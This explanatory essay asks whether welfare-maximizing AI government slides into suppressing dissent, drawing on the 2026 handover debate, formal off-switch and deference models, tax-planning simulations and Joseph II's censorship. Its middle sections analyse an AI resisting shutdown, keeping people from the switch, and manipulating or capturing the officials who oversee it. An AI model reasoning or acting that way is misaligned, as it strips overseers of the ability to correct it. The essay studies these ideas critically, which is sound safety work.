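# When welfare-maximizing governance by AI slides into suppressing dissent

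## The question, the terms and the historical cases

Welfare-maximizing governance is rule that judges every policy by how much it raises the well-being of the governed. Political writers have assigned this job to kings, expert ministries, planning computers and, most recently, artificial intelligence. A recurring problem is that a ruler who feels sure of what is good for a population can come to see opposition as waste, delay or error, and act to remove it while still claiming to serve the people who object. No AI system governs a country, so the evidence on whether one would do the same is indirect. It comes from human rulers and planners with comparable aims, and from how present AI systems behave in much smaller roles.

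### The dispute of November 2026

The question became public through a dispute between AI companies. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by the news site Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come to agree that humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not say how many employees were involved, so the article is decent evidence that the view exists inside Anthropic but poor evidence of how common it is. Mills also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told the *New York Times* in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that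 in many other cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Executives at Meta and OpenAI took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible", according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of the month, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wanted the labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each increase.

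Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had supplied one of the quarrel's terms, "silent consensus," a week before the Axios story. It comes from the title of his essay on OpenAI's site, Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from an October lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told the audience that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes more and more control of companies and governing bodies. He said people expect this future because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it is good. Ball said he despised the consensus, but conceded that he might be wrong and that much of liberalism may have to go if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones.

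Amodei answered Axios the same day, writing that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for greater efficiency or safety (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). According to Castro, he compared the matter to the old argument over autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decides faster, speed does not justify giving up self-government. The word "never" makes legitimacy a *constraint*, a rule that no amount of expected benefit may override, rather than a value to be weighed against others.

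Amodei also distinguished between AI that governs and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposes the first and often favors the second. This distinction may not hold. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. He offered this as one possibility among others and said the scheme could derive from human values, but distributing a society's income is governing in any ordinary sense of the word.

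Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the post consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. The closest thing to a contradiction was a 2023 company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and Mowshowitz doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and found much more explicit statements from other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argued that Amodei's private belief hardly mattered because nobody had voted for the project of replacing people with machines.

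The worry is that such an arrangement could lead to silencing dissenters even when everyone sets it up with good intentions. Nobody quoted in this exchange proposed silencing anyone.

### The case for a benevolent optimizer

Most defenders of a handover do not want AI to replace humanity. The essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea in "Against Against Handover" in October 2026. By Parekh's account (2026, in *AI*), Alexander distinguishes successionists, who want AI to rule the Earth after humans even at the expense of human interests, from handoverists, who put human interests first. Handoverists think those interests may be best served by giving control to aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the aims people meant it to have. Alexander sketched five arrangements, including President Claude, Parliament of Angels and God. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads him as favoring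 the one called God, in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

The argument rests mainly on competence. If an AI demonstrably cures diseases, prevents disasters and keeps people from harm better than any human official, then every decision left to humans leads to avoidable deaths. On this view, as Mills summarizes it, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. The argument also concerns motive. In *Rule by AI*, a blogger's interview with Claude, Koenfucius (2026) points out that human politicians bring biases and self-interest to the job. The blogger asks why, if engineers really did solve alignment, the AI should remain a mere adviser to people with those flaws.

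Others reach the same conclusion reluctantly. A lab employee told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not a preferred outcome, but was much better than everybody dying. Mowshowitz holds that nobody has produced a stable alternative other than not building superintelligence. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the labs supports some version of handover, and that support is higher inside the labs. This estimate is based on Teslo's impression after three weeks of living in San Francisco, not on a survey.

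Proponents compare governing with driving. They say that once statistics show that autonomous cars crash less than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. The comparison works where everyone agrees on what counts as success. The definition of a crash is clear, cars make millions of comparable trips, and a regulator can count the crashes. Some parts of government are similar, such as flood warnings or the timing of a vaccination campaign. But a passenger in a self-driving car still picks the destination, and politics is largely an argument about which goals to pursue. A defender can reply that a capable enough AI would find out what people want and balance their wishes better than a parliament does. That may be true, but Teslo objects that it is hard to see where most of humanity gives its consent.

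When the machine drives better, a person who insists on driving endangers others. The comparison also implies, awkwardly, that a citizen who insists on a different policy causes avoidable deaths.

French economists made a similar case in the 1760s. The physiocrats, a school around the royal physician François Quesnay, believed that society has a natural order, founded on property and free trade, which reason can discover much as it discovers geometry. In *L'Ordre naturel et essentiel des sociétés politiques* (1767), Pierre-Paul Le Mercier de la Rivière, a former administrator of Martinique, argued that if the right laws are evident, an assembly that bargains over them can only make them worse, and dividing power only helps private interests entrench themselves. One hereditary monarch should therefore hold all power. Le Mercier called this "legal despotism", to distinguish it from the arbitrary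 kind, and his model despot was Euclid, whose theorems people accept without being forced to. Today's AI enthusiasts hope for a ruler with no self-interest. Le Mercier instead proposed giving the monarch a fixed share of the land's net product, so that the crown could grow rich only as the nation did.

Le Mercier thought a nation comes to see the evidence through free examination and public instruction, so he did not want critics silenced. But he was confident about how the examination would end. In his view, anyone who had followed the whole demonstration and still disagreed could only be ignorant or self-interested. The abbé de Mably objected in 1768 that political truths, unlike Euclid's, meet resistance from people's passions and interests. That is correct, but it leaves unchallenged the important assumption that the person who disagrees is the one in error.

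### The terms

A *welfare objective* is a single measure of a population's well-being that a ruler or system tries to maximize. It can be a published figure, such as income per head, or a loose standard, such as a king's idea of the general good, so long as the king ranks policies by it. Health, liberty and a voice in public affairs may all count toward it, but because they are combined into one measure, a large enough gain in one can make up for a loss in another. The *planner* is the monarch, agency or AI system that tries to choose the policy *p* with the highest resulting welfare, *W*(*p*).

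*Dissent* is open objection to a policy or to those who make it, by speech, press, petition, vote, strike or protest. A farmer who quietly hides grain from a collector is not dissenting in this sense, because he does not object openly. Such evasion also matters, often because people resort to it when dissent is too risky, but a planner learns different things from it than from dissent.

*Suppression* is any act that makes dissent harder, riskier or less visible, from censorship and arrest to quiet filtering. This covers the work of a secret police force, but also a website ranking complaints about its owner on the tenth page of results. The definition is wide because a well-meaning planner is most likely to adopt the early and mild forms. As a result, knowing that an act is suppression helps very little in judging how bad it is.

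*The drift* is a government's move from tolerating dissent, to treating it as inefficiency, to suppressing it, while still claiming to pursue welfare. The term excludes regimes that banned opposition from their first day and rulers who stop claiming to care about the public. Because the aim only has to be stated, one can identify a case of the drift without first deciding whether the ruler was sincere.

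Violent sabotage is different from dissent, and any government may stop people from blowing up bridges or attacking officials, even if it tolerates all spoken criticism. But a strike by power station workers may cut off as much power as a bomb would, and a planner who looks only at the effect on *W* has no reason to treat the two differently. The distinction has to depend on whether people use force against persons or property, or directly prepare to. Some cases are still hard to classify under this test. A road blockade becomes harmful when it holds up an ambulance. Listeners may disagree about whether a speech states an opinion or gives an instruction. An intruder who breaks into a government computer to publish evidence of wrongdoing has used a kind of force and has also dissented. The government that classifies these acts is usually their target and has a strong incentive to call them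 sabotage, which is a strong reason to let somebody else decide, such as an independent court.

### The historical cases

*Reformist absolutism* was unchecked monarchy whose rulers justified their power by reforming for their subjects' good. Historians more often call it enlightened absolutism, and they have argued about the label since the German scholar Wilhelm Roscher formally described it in 1847. Most of these monarchs ruled in the eighteenth century. They read Enlightenment philosophers, and some hosted them at court. Frederick II of Prussia said his main work was to fight ignorance and prejudice and to make people as happy as human nature and his means allowed. Officials began to collect censuses, harvest reports and trade figures, which let them put numbers on the general good. The slogan that historians attach to Joseph II of Austria, "everything for the people, nothing by the people",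 summarizes what these monarchs offered their subjects.

*Cybernetic planning* means running an economy or population as a system steered by measurement and feedback. It is named after cybernetics, the study of control and communication that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched in 1948. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. Planners in several countries hoped to control factories this way, and some hoped to control births. In engineering, a *disturbance* is an outside influence that pushes a system off its target and that the controller tries to cancel, such as an open window in a heated room. The people who design an economic planning system choose whether to treat a petition as a disturbance or as a sign that somebody has set the wrong target.

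Five historical cases offer a fair test of the idea that welfare-maximizing governance slides into suppressing dissent, partly because they differ widely in ideology and in the planner's power.

| Planner | Place and dates | Declared aim |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph II | Habsburg monarchy, sole rule 1780–1790 | The good of all subjects through rational, uniform administration |
| Project Cybersyn, under President Salvador Allende | Chile, 1971–1973 | Coordination of nationalized industry for the benefit of workers and the public |
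| Computer-network planning, led by Viktor Glushkov | Soviet Union, from 1962 | Better planning of the whole economy |
| The one-child policy | China, 1980–2015 | Higher living standards through fewer births |
| Sterilization drives under the Emergency | India, 1975–1977 | Less poverty through slower population growth |

All of these planners depended on clerks, soldiers or engineers who could delay carrying out orders. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, argues that political power has always needed large-scale human cooperation and that advanced AI may end that need. If so, the historical cases could understate the danger of an AI planner. They could also overstate it, since an AI planner, unlike an eighteenth-century king, could be built and tested for good conduct before taking office.

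### Two explanations of the drift

Suppose a ruler promised to improve people's welfare and ended up jailing critics. One explanation is that the ruler was never benevolent, promised welfare to gain power, and tolerated critics only while they posed little threat to that power. The rival explanation is that benevolence led to the repression. The ruler wanted people to be better off, believed a policy would achieve this, and thought each objection would cause a delay that harmed someone.

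If suppression comes from rulers' selfishness, advocates of AI government have a good answer to the historical cases, because an AI that people had verified to be free of selfish aims would lack the motive to suppress dissent. That answer fails if suppression can come from sincere devotion to a welfare objective. Aligning an AI more closely with that objective would then remove the laziness, vanity and fear that sometimes kept human planners from going further.

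The two explanations predict different conduct. A ruler bent on power should tolerate criticism of particular policies so long as his own position is safe, and should go after rivals even when they support the reforms. A sincere planner should do roughly the reverse, ignoring personal insults and punishing loyal subjects who delay the program. Repression should follow threats to the ruler's position under the first explanation, and stalled reforms or missed targets under the second. A ruler who sacrifices income, popularity or allies for a policy, and then punishes those who object to it, is also hard to explain as a cynic. Private letters can support either explanation, though less firmly than one would like, since people can deceive themselves in private writing.

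These tests stop working when a ruler sincerely believes that the reforms will fail without him. He then sees any threat to his position as a threat to the general welfare, and behaves just as the cynic does. A regime can also contain both types, with a believer at the top who sets the target and careerists below who silence anyone who stands in the way of meeting it. Some historians would say that motive explains less than opportunity, because rulers of every character suppress dissent when nobody can stop them. Testing that claim requires finding sincere planners who did face someone able to stop them, and seeing whether their critics fared any better.

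## How a welfare objective comes to count opposition as a cost

If sincere benevolence can lead a planner to silence critics, it should be possible to write out the reasoning step by step. The decision model below is an original illustration of that reasoning, with made-up numbers. It is not evidence of how often rulers reason this way.

### A planner's arithmetic

Suppose a planner wants to rebuild a city's water supply. Residents gain 100 units of welfare if the plan is sound and lose 200 if it has a serious flaw. Opponents demand hearings and march outside the waterworks. Tolerating them delays the project, and residents lose 10 units because they drink bad water in the meantime. The opponents have an even chance of exposing a flaw before the pipes go in, but also a one-in-ten chance of stopping a sound plan. The planner could instead ban their meetings, which would lower welfare by 4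 units through policing and resentment.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Planner's confidence that the policy is good | varies |
| *B* | Gain from a good policy | 100 |
| *L* | Loss from a bad policy | 200 |
| *q* | Chance that opposition exposes a bad policy in time | 0.5 |
| *f* | Chance that opposition blocks a good policy | 0.1 |
| *c* | Cost of the delay | 10 |
| *s* | Cost of suppression | 4 |

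If the planner tolerates the opposition, expected welfare is *p*(1 − *f*)*B* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*L* − *c*. If it suppresses the opposition, expected welfare is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *s*. Subtracting one from the other shows that the planner tolerates opposition only if

(1 − *p*)*qL* + *s* > *pfB* + *c*

The left side is the harm that critics would prevent, plus the loss avoided by not suppressing them. The right side is the good that critics would wrongly block, plus the delay they would cause.

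At 80 percent confidence the sides are 24 and 18, so the planner lets the opponents speak. At 95 percent they are 9 and 19.5, so it bans the meetings. The decision changes at about 85.5 percent because the planner thinks a flaw is less likely, although the opponents are no worse at finding one than before.

The confidence level at which the planner switches to suppression depends on how much welfare is lost by suppressing. If nothing is lost, the planner suppresses at about 82 percent confidence. If 30 units are lost, the planner never does, because even a planner certain of the policy expects to lose only 20 units by tolerating opposition. AI may well reduce the losses from enforcement, which would lead less confident planners to suppress.

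The planner has more reason to tolerate critics when a mistake would do more harm. If a flawed water system would lose 1,000 units instead of 200, a planner with 95 percent confidence expects to lose 29 units by suppressing the marches and 19.5 by tolerating them, so it tolerates them. But a planner that is completely certain multiplies the possible loss by zero, however large it is. A larger promised gain favors suppression. If the plan would bring 1,000 units and the possible loss stays at 200, the planner suppresses at any confidence above 47 percent, because wrongly blocking the plan would now forfeit so much. This is worrying because some people expect superintelligent AI to do a great deal of good.

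A planner with a low opinion of its critics will suppress them even when it is less sure of its plan. If it is only 80 percent sure, but thinks the opponents would catch one flaw in five, it compares 12 with 18 and suppresses them. Le Mercier thought little of anyone who still disagreed, so he would have put *q* close to zero.

Now suppose the planner is 95 percent confident in its plan, but plans like this one succeed only 80 percent of the time. It bans the meetings, expecting 81 units of welfare. The planner is trying to help people, but the ban leaves them worse off on average, because its true expected value is 36 units and tolerating the opposition would have brought 42.

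A defender of AI government could reasonably reply that a planner that knew its 95 percent forecasts came true 80 percent of the time would use the lower figure and tolerate the opposition, and that an AI may be better than a king at keeping such a record. The record would help, although planners stay overconfident partly because people are silent about past mistakes. It would not help when the planner is rightly 95 percent sure. Suppression then brings 81 units, compared with 70.5 for tolerance, so the planner has made no error by its own measure.

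The measure can easily be extended to include what people lose when they may not speak. If being heard is worth 20 units to the residents, this planner never suppresses. But the planner still weighs those 20 units against everything else, and if the promised gain rises to 1,000, it suppresses at any confidence above 57 percent. A constraint would instead remove suppression from the planner's options.

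### The off-switch game

The planner's confidence and the critic's judgment also determine the outcome in a well-known model of AI control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan worth *U* to the human, but it does not know *U*. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human, so it is as benevolent as a planner can be.

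The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = E[*π*(*U*)*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

where E means the expected value and *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead. A perfectly rational human allows it when *U* is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Waiting then keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human Δ is never negative, and that it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

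*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the four designers of the off-switch game. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking right away has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90 percent sure that she wants the hotel. Booking right away is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Rob still asks, but the advantage of asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

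People also make mistakes. If the robot is certain what the human wants, waiting is optimal only if the human never errs, and even then the robot gains nothing by it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, the toddler cannot judge its driving, and nobody would want it to show the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they derive

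Δ = *σ*²E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

The first term multiplies the robot's uncertainty by how strongly the human's decision responds to the plan's real value. The second multiplies how good or bad the plan looks by the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. When a confident robot faces an erratic human, the result is negative and the robot stops deferring. Two later game-theoretic papers reach compatible results. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too sure of what an irrational human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfectly rational human, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

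Neth shows that a little human error can make it better for Rob to act without asking Alice. Suppose Alice sometimes says yes when she means no, or the reverse. If Rob is 90 percent sure about the hotel, an error rate of about 1.2 percent is enough to make booking without asking the better choice. The same calculation gives about 31 percent when Rob is 60 percent sure, a threshold about 25 times higher.

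Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring. At an error rate of 2 percent, Rob is willing to hear Alice's answer but will book the hotel whatever she says. Many governments have similarly held consultations that had no bearing on what they then did.

The result also depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that models the human as part of its surroundings, with a fixed probability of pressing the switch whether the plan is good or bad. This robot never does better by waiting than by taking the best of its other options. It treats the person as what a control engineer would call a disturbance. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that mainstream AI research largely makes the same assumption, because it trains systems against a fixed world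 in which other people are patterns to predict. They also think that correcting the objective would not solve the problem, since a system perfectly aligned with its specification can still cause harm when people react to it.

The game's result is less reassuring in politics. In the game, one person holds the switch and only her welfare counts, so her refusal is direct evidence that the plan is bad. A farmer who objects to a reservoir that would flood his land gives evidence about his own losses. The planner may already have counted those losses in full and found that the city gains more, so it can believe everything he says and still see no reason to stop. Uncertainty about total welfare protects critics who may know something the planner does not, but it doesn't protect a minority whose losses are well known and outweighed by others' gains.

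### Fully updated deference

Even critics who know something may be protected only temporarily, because a machine becomes less uncertain as it learns. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out this objection. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization.

Suppose an AI has three theories of what people want and gives each a one-third chance. It starts acting on the first, and its programmers try to switch it off. The AI takes this as evidence against the first theory, which leaves the other two at 50 percent each. If it picks one, it may well be wrong, and a compromise might satisfy neither. The programmers know what they want, so, as in the off-switch result, the AI may do best by shutting down and leaving the job to them, even if they are less capable. But it could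 instead keep people away from the switch, study them until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that theory. If it is much more capable than people are, this is better than shutting down. An AI that expects to learn enough later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still unsure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed the gap. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. They warned that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the off switch, learn what it needed, and then decide.

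Arbital argues that an AI defers to people only because it thinks their behavior reflects what they really want, so it can learn from watching them. If designers made the AI believe that it had nothing more to learn this way, it would have no reason to defer. If no evidence could ever settle what people want, the AI would average over the possibilities and pursue the average as though it were a fixed goal.

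Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) includes Russell's reply to Yudkowsky. Russell's best point is that studying people is itself an action. People may object to it if it uses scarce resources or blocks the train tracks, so an uncertain AI would ask permission for that too. It would observe without asking only when it knew that doing so was harmless. Russell also thought Yudkowsky's objection assumed an AI that was certain of a terrible goal, which can happen only if its starting beliefs ruled out what people actually want. If its picture of human wishes were off by a tenth of a percent, people would probably still do far better than they would on their own.

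Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when the expected benefit of more information no longer justifies getting it, which can happen well before the AI is certain. It can also predict this point and protect itself in advance. He expected any learning rule people now know how to write to settle on goals far from human values. Alexander did not take a side, but thought the dispute depended on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody could correct.

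Suppose Russell is right and the AI learns people's interests almost perfectly. That would be good in many ways, but the AI would then have no use for objections. In the water example, suppose sensors and household surveys would catch four in five flaws anyway, so public opposition adds only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a flaw. The planner with 80 percent confidence now compares 8 with 18 and bans the meetings. A ruler who permits criticism only because it is informative has no reason to keep permitting it once there is a better source of information.

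Some researchers respond by trying to make shutdown independent of what the machine believes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines the formal theory behind the off-switch game and calls for a shutdown button that works even if the machine's starting beliefs or goals contain errors. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof that no single reward score can satisfy all five standard criteria for a machine that accepts correction. It instead ranks separate safety goals above the task.

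### Managing the people who hold the switch

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) accepts that an AI that maximizes human welfare has no reason to kill humans, and asks what it would do about the people who can overrule it. The argument applies to a "settled" agent, one that sees no value in being overruled, either as evidence about its goal or as a check on its own mistakes. Its expected success is *X** − *d*, where *X** is what it would achieve if nobody ever intervened, and *d* is the chance of an intervention multiplied by the damage it would do. Human oversight can therefore only lower a settled agent's expected success, so the agent counts it as a cost. Clark admits that this step is almost true by definition.

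Interventions that protect people also serve a welfare-maximizing agent's goal. But operators and regulators sometimes intervene because of liability, competition or political pressure, and those interventions can lower welfare. The agent can accept the loss, make itself indispensable, influence the overseers so that they intervene less often, or remove them. Clark compares these options by multiplying each one's chance of success by how much of *d* it would recover, then subtracting the losses from the attempt itself and the risk of provoking a harsher intervention. Killing the population fails this comparison because it destroys the welfare the agent is trying to increase, but influencing a few overseers may pass.

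The overseers are a small part of the population. Suppose 500 officials can overrule an AI that governs 50 million people. If it manipulates those officials and harms nobody else, the total loss of welfare is one hundred-thousandth of what it would be if everyone suffered the same loss, so almost any benefit to the population would outweigh it.

This conclusion depends on the definition of welfare. If everyone is worse off when they lose control over how they are governed, then capturing 500 officials harms 50 million people, and the small number of officials no longer matters. The argument also fails if the agent is forbidden to manipulate anyone, whatever the benefit, or if it expects the overseers to catch enough of its mistakes to justify keeping them. An agent that overseers rarely interrupt has little to gain from managing them. The argument is theoretical, and Clark acknowledges that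 researchers dispute how common settled agents are. But income, health and reported happiness are much easier to measure than control over one's government, so I expect real welfare objectives to leave that control out.

Overseers may also stop intervening because the AI has earned their trust. Clark calls this trust if the overseers can still see what the AI does and choose not to intervene, and capture if the AI has distorted what they see. The overseers may be unable to tell which has happened, and an agent that values only welfare has no reason to prefer trust to capture.

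### A welfare objective in code

Researchers have already built small planners with an explicit welfare objective. The best known is the AI Economist (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats the ones that score well. Simulated citizens learn to earn income while avoiding too much work, and a simulated planner learns to set their taxes. Each side keeps adapting to the other.

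One of the planner's objectives is equality multiplied by productivity. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same income and 0 when one citizen has all of it, and productivity is total income. A society with equality of 0.6 and income of 1,000 scores 600. If equality falls to 0.5 while income rises to 1,300, the score rises to 650, so the planner would choose the richer, less equal society. It still can't ignore equality or productivity completely, because the score is zero if either is zero.

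In the simplest simulated economies, the planner found the tax that economic theory recommends. In a more complex one with four citizens, it outperformed a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a margin of 12 percent on equality times productivity and 8 percent on a welfare measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. The survey cautions that the ranking depends on the chosen measure and on citizens responding only in ways the simulation allows.

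In *The AI Economist* (2021), the longer preprint, each citizen has 50 possible actions. They can walk around a map to gather wood and stone, trade these at various prices, build houses for income, or do nothing. They cannot complain, petition, vote or organize. If they idle in protest and income falls by 2 percent, a score of 600 drops to 588, just as it would if they idled because they were tired. The planner receives no information about whether they think the tax is unfair.

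Trivedi and colleagues write that people who see an arrangement as illegitimate resist it, get around it or withdraw from it. The simulated citizens could withdraw by not working, and some learned to get around the tax by gaming it. But the simulation included neither open resistance nor any means of suppressing it. This is a reasonable simplification for a tool meant to study taxes. It would be a poor basis for concluding that a planner with the same objective could run a country, because nobody in the simulation could tell the planner that its objective was wrong.

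Most successors keep the same design. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) reuses the AI Economist's simulated world and also measures welfare as equality times productivity. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a large language model as the planner and reports a better balance of equality and productivity than the Saez formula.

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the citizens opinions. Language models play up to 100 workers with backgrounds drawn from US census data, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that high taxes punish success. In one version, each worker decides whether it is satisfied with the tax system, and a dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount of utility, the model's measure of well-being. The planner maximizes a weighted sum of the workers' utility, so dissatisfaction directly lowers that sum.

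The planner receives charts of incomes and utilities but not the workers' reasons. In one example from Karten and colleagues, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 finds the tax burden acceptable but thinks the government spends money inefficiently. The verdict is "satisfied", which leaves out the complaint about spending. A planner that receives only the verdict would have no reason to look into that complaint.

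In another version, the workers vote at the end of each year to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger, and the candidates write platforms to persuade them. Karten and colleagues report that voting raised welfare further, a mildly encouraging sign that a welfare objective can coexist with the power to dismiss the planner. But the planner could only change tax rates. It could not cancel the election or hide the challenger's platform, so the experiment does not show whether it would have done either if it could.

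## Reforming monarchs who freed the press and then policed it

Unlike the simulated tax planners, Joseph II could ban a book, hire informers or expel a bookseller, and he did all three during his nine years as sole ruler of the Habsburg monarchy. He also allowed his subjects much more criticism than his mother, Maria Theresa, had. He had waited fifteen years as her co-regent before her death in November 1780 gave him sole control of territories that stretched from the Austrian Netherlands, roughly today's Belgium, to Hungary and Galicia.

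Joseph judged policies by something close to a welfare objective. A 2010 essay in the New York Review of Books quotes his claim that he acted solely for "the general good of the state" and of the majority of its people. He averaged 690 edicts a year for the Austrian and Bohemian lands, compared with just under 100 a year in Maria Theresa's last decade (Scott 2010, *A Habsburg Emperor for the Next Century*). He abolished personal serfdom in Bohemia, gave Protestant and Orthodox congregations a legal right to exist, and closed more than 700 monasteries, using much of their income for parishes and schools.

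### Criticism in the service of reform

In *Censorship of Literature in Austria*, Bachleitner (2022) used the surviving lists to count 4,701 titles that Maria Theresa's censors banned between 1751 and 1780, about 157 a year. In June 1781, Joseph issued a new regulation instructing censors to be strict with bawdy popular writing and lenient with works of learning. They could no longer forbid criticism of anyone, from "the sovereign" to "the lowliest subject", unless it was a mere lampoon. The regulation especially favored authors who signed their names, on the grounds that anyone who loves truth should be glad to receive it. Systematic attacks on Christianity remained illegal. The same regulation abolished the provincial censorship commissions so that only Vienna could ban a book, which gave the central government more control over writers even as they gained more freedom.

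The effect on the list of banned books was large. When the censors revised it in 1784, they kept only 845 of the old bans and added 184 new ones. New bans also became rarer. Bachleitner found 641 for the years 1783 to 1791, compared with 1,580 for 1770 to 1780, even though German publishers published about a third more titles a year by 1790 than in 1780.

The new freedom helped Joseph's reforms, many of which took power or money from the Catholic Church. Pamphleteers argued over these measures, and Beales notes in *Joseph II* (2009), the standard biography, that Joseph or his ministers commissioned or inspired some of the pamphlets. Meanwhile, the censors restricted what the Church could publish. They banned some papal bulls and ordered priests to cover prayer-book passages about popes who had deposed monarchs. In 1782 they objected to the wording of a notice in which the archbishop of Vienna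 announced an indulgence for the pope's visit.

Supporters of the emperor could also be punished. In 1782, while Joseph was trying to settle his quarrel with the pope, the poet Lorenz Leopold Haschka published an ode that praised Joseph and called the pope a greedy, bloody, haughty monk. The authorities fined the publisher 100 ducats and barred Haschka from publishing in Austria until February 1784. The case suggests that Joseph's tolerance depended partly on whether a text was useful to him then, but it is weak evidence by itself because many governments of the period would have punished an insult to a visiting sovereign.

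Joseph II was more patient with complaints about his own government. The poet Joseph von Retzer had written that Austria lacked nothing but freedom. According to a contemporary, the emperor responded by making him a censor. One would expect a sincere planner to behave this way.

On February 24, 1787, Joseph went further and let printers in Vienna print manuscripts without prior approval. Bachleitner rejects the term "freedom of the press", which historians have often used for this change, because censors still had to approve each book after printing. If they rejected it, the publisher had already paid for an edition he could not sell at home. The rule also applied only in Vienna, and in early 1788 the central office repeatedly reminded officials in Bohemia that manuscripts there still needed approval before printing.

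Bachleitner also puts the famous "flood of pamphlets" at no more than 2,000 to 3,000 titles over a decade. More reliable trade figures show hardly any growth in Austrian book exports after 1773, although many histories repeat that exports grew more than twentyfold. Joseph widened public debate in Vienna, though less than the older accounts claim.

### The secret police

In 1765 Joseph wrote that a ruler should not punish where nobody had complained, or fight evils he did not know about. Twenty years later he was paying people to look for such evils. Count Johann Anton Pergen, a diplomat and administrator who ran the Vienna police, organized a secret service for him. In 1786 Joseph sent every provincial governor a secret instruction for this service, with a handwritten order to show it only to the police directors. Schembor (2014), in a study of the early Austrian police, reports that the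 service watched people it considered politically dangerous or interesting and also reported on the popular mood.

Pergen described the secret police's work to Joseph's successor on March 2, 1790, ten days after Joseph died. His report, translated as *"Police Minister" Johann Anton Pergen Briefs Emperor Leopold II*, lists five main tasks. Three are usual for a security service, namely finding dangerous people, watching foreign embassies and protecting the ruler's family. Another is to detect discontent, "nipping such manifestations in the bud wherever possible". The last is to prepare the public for a coming decree, without being noticed, when the ruler wants this done.

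Because the police had to detect discontent of any kind, a village angry about a badly drafted law would come to Pergen's attention in the same way as a conspiracy. The task of preparing the public for decrees is stranger, because people can't answer a government that influences them in secret, as they could if it argued openly. Pergen's report is good evidence that the police had this duty, but it gives no example of them carrying it out, so it doesn't show how often they did. He was also writing to a new employer and had reason to make his department sound important. Police reports were a poor substitute for open criticism, since even Pergen admitted that most people who offered to spy only wanted money and that one of them had recently deceived Joseph.

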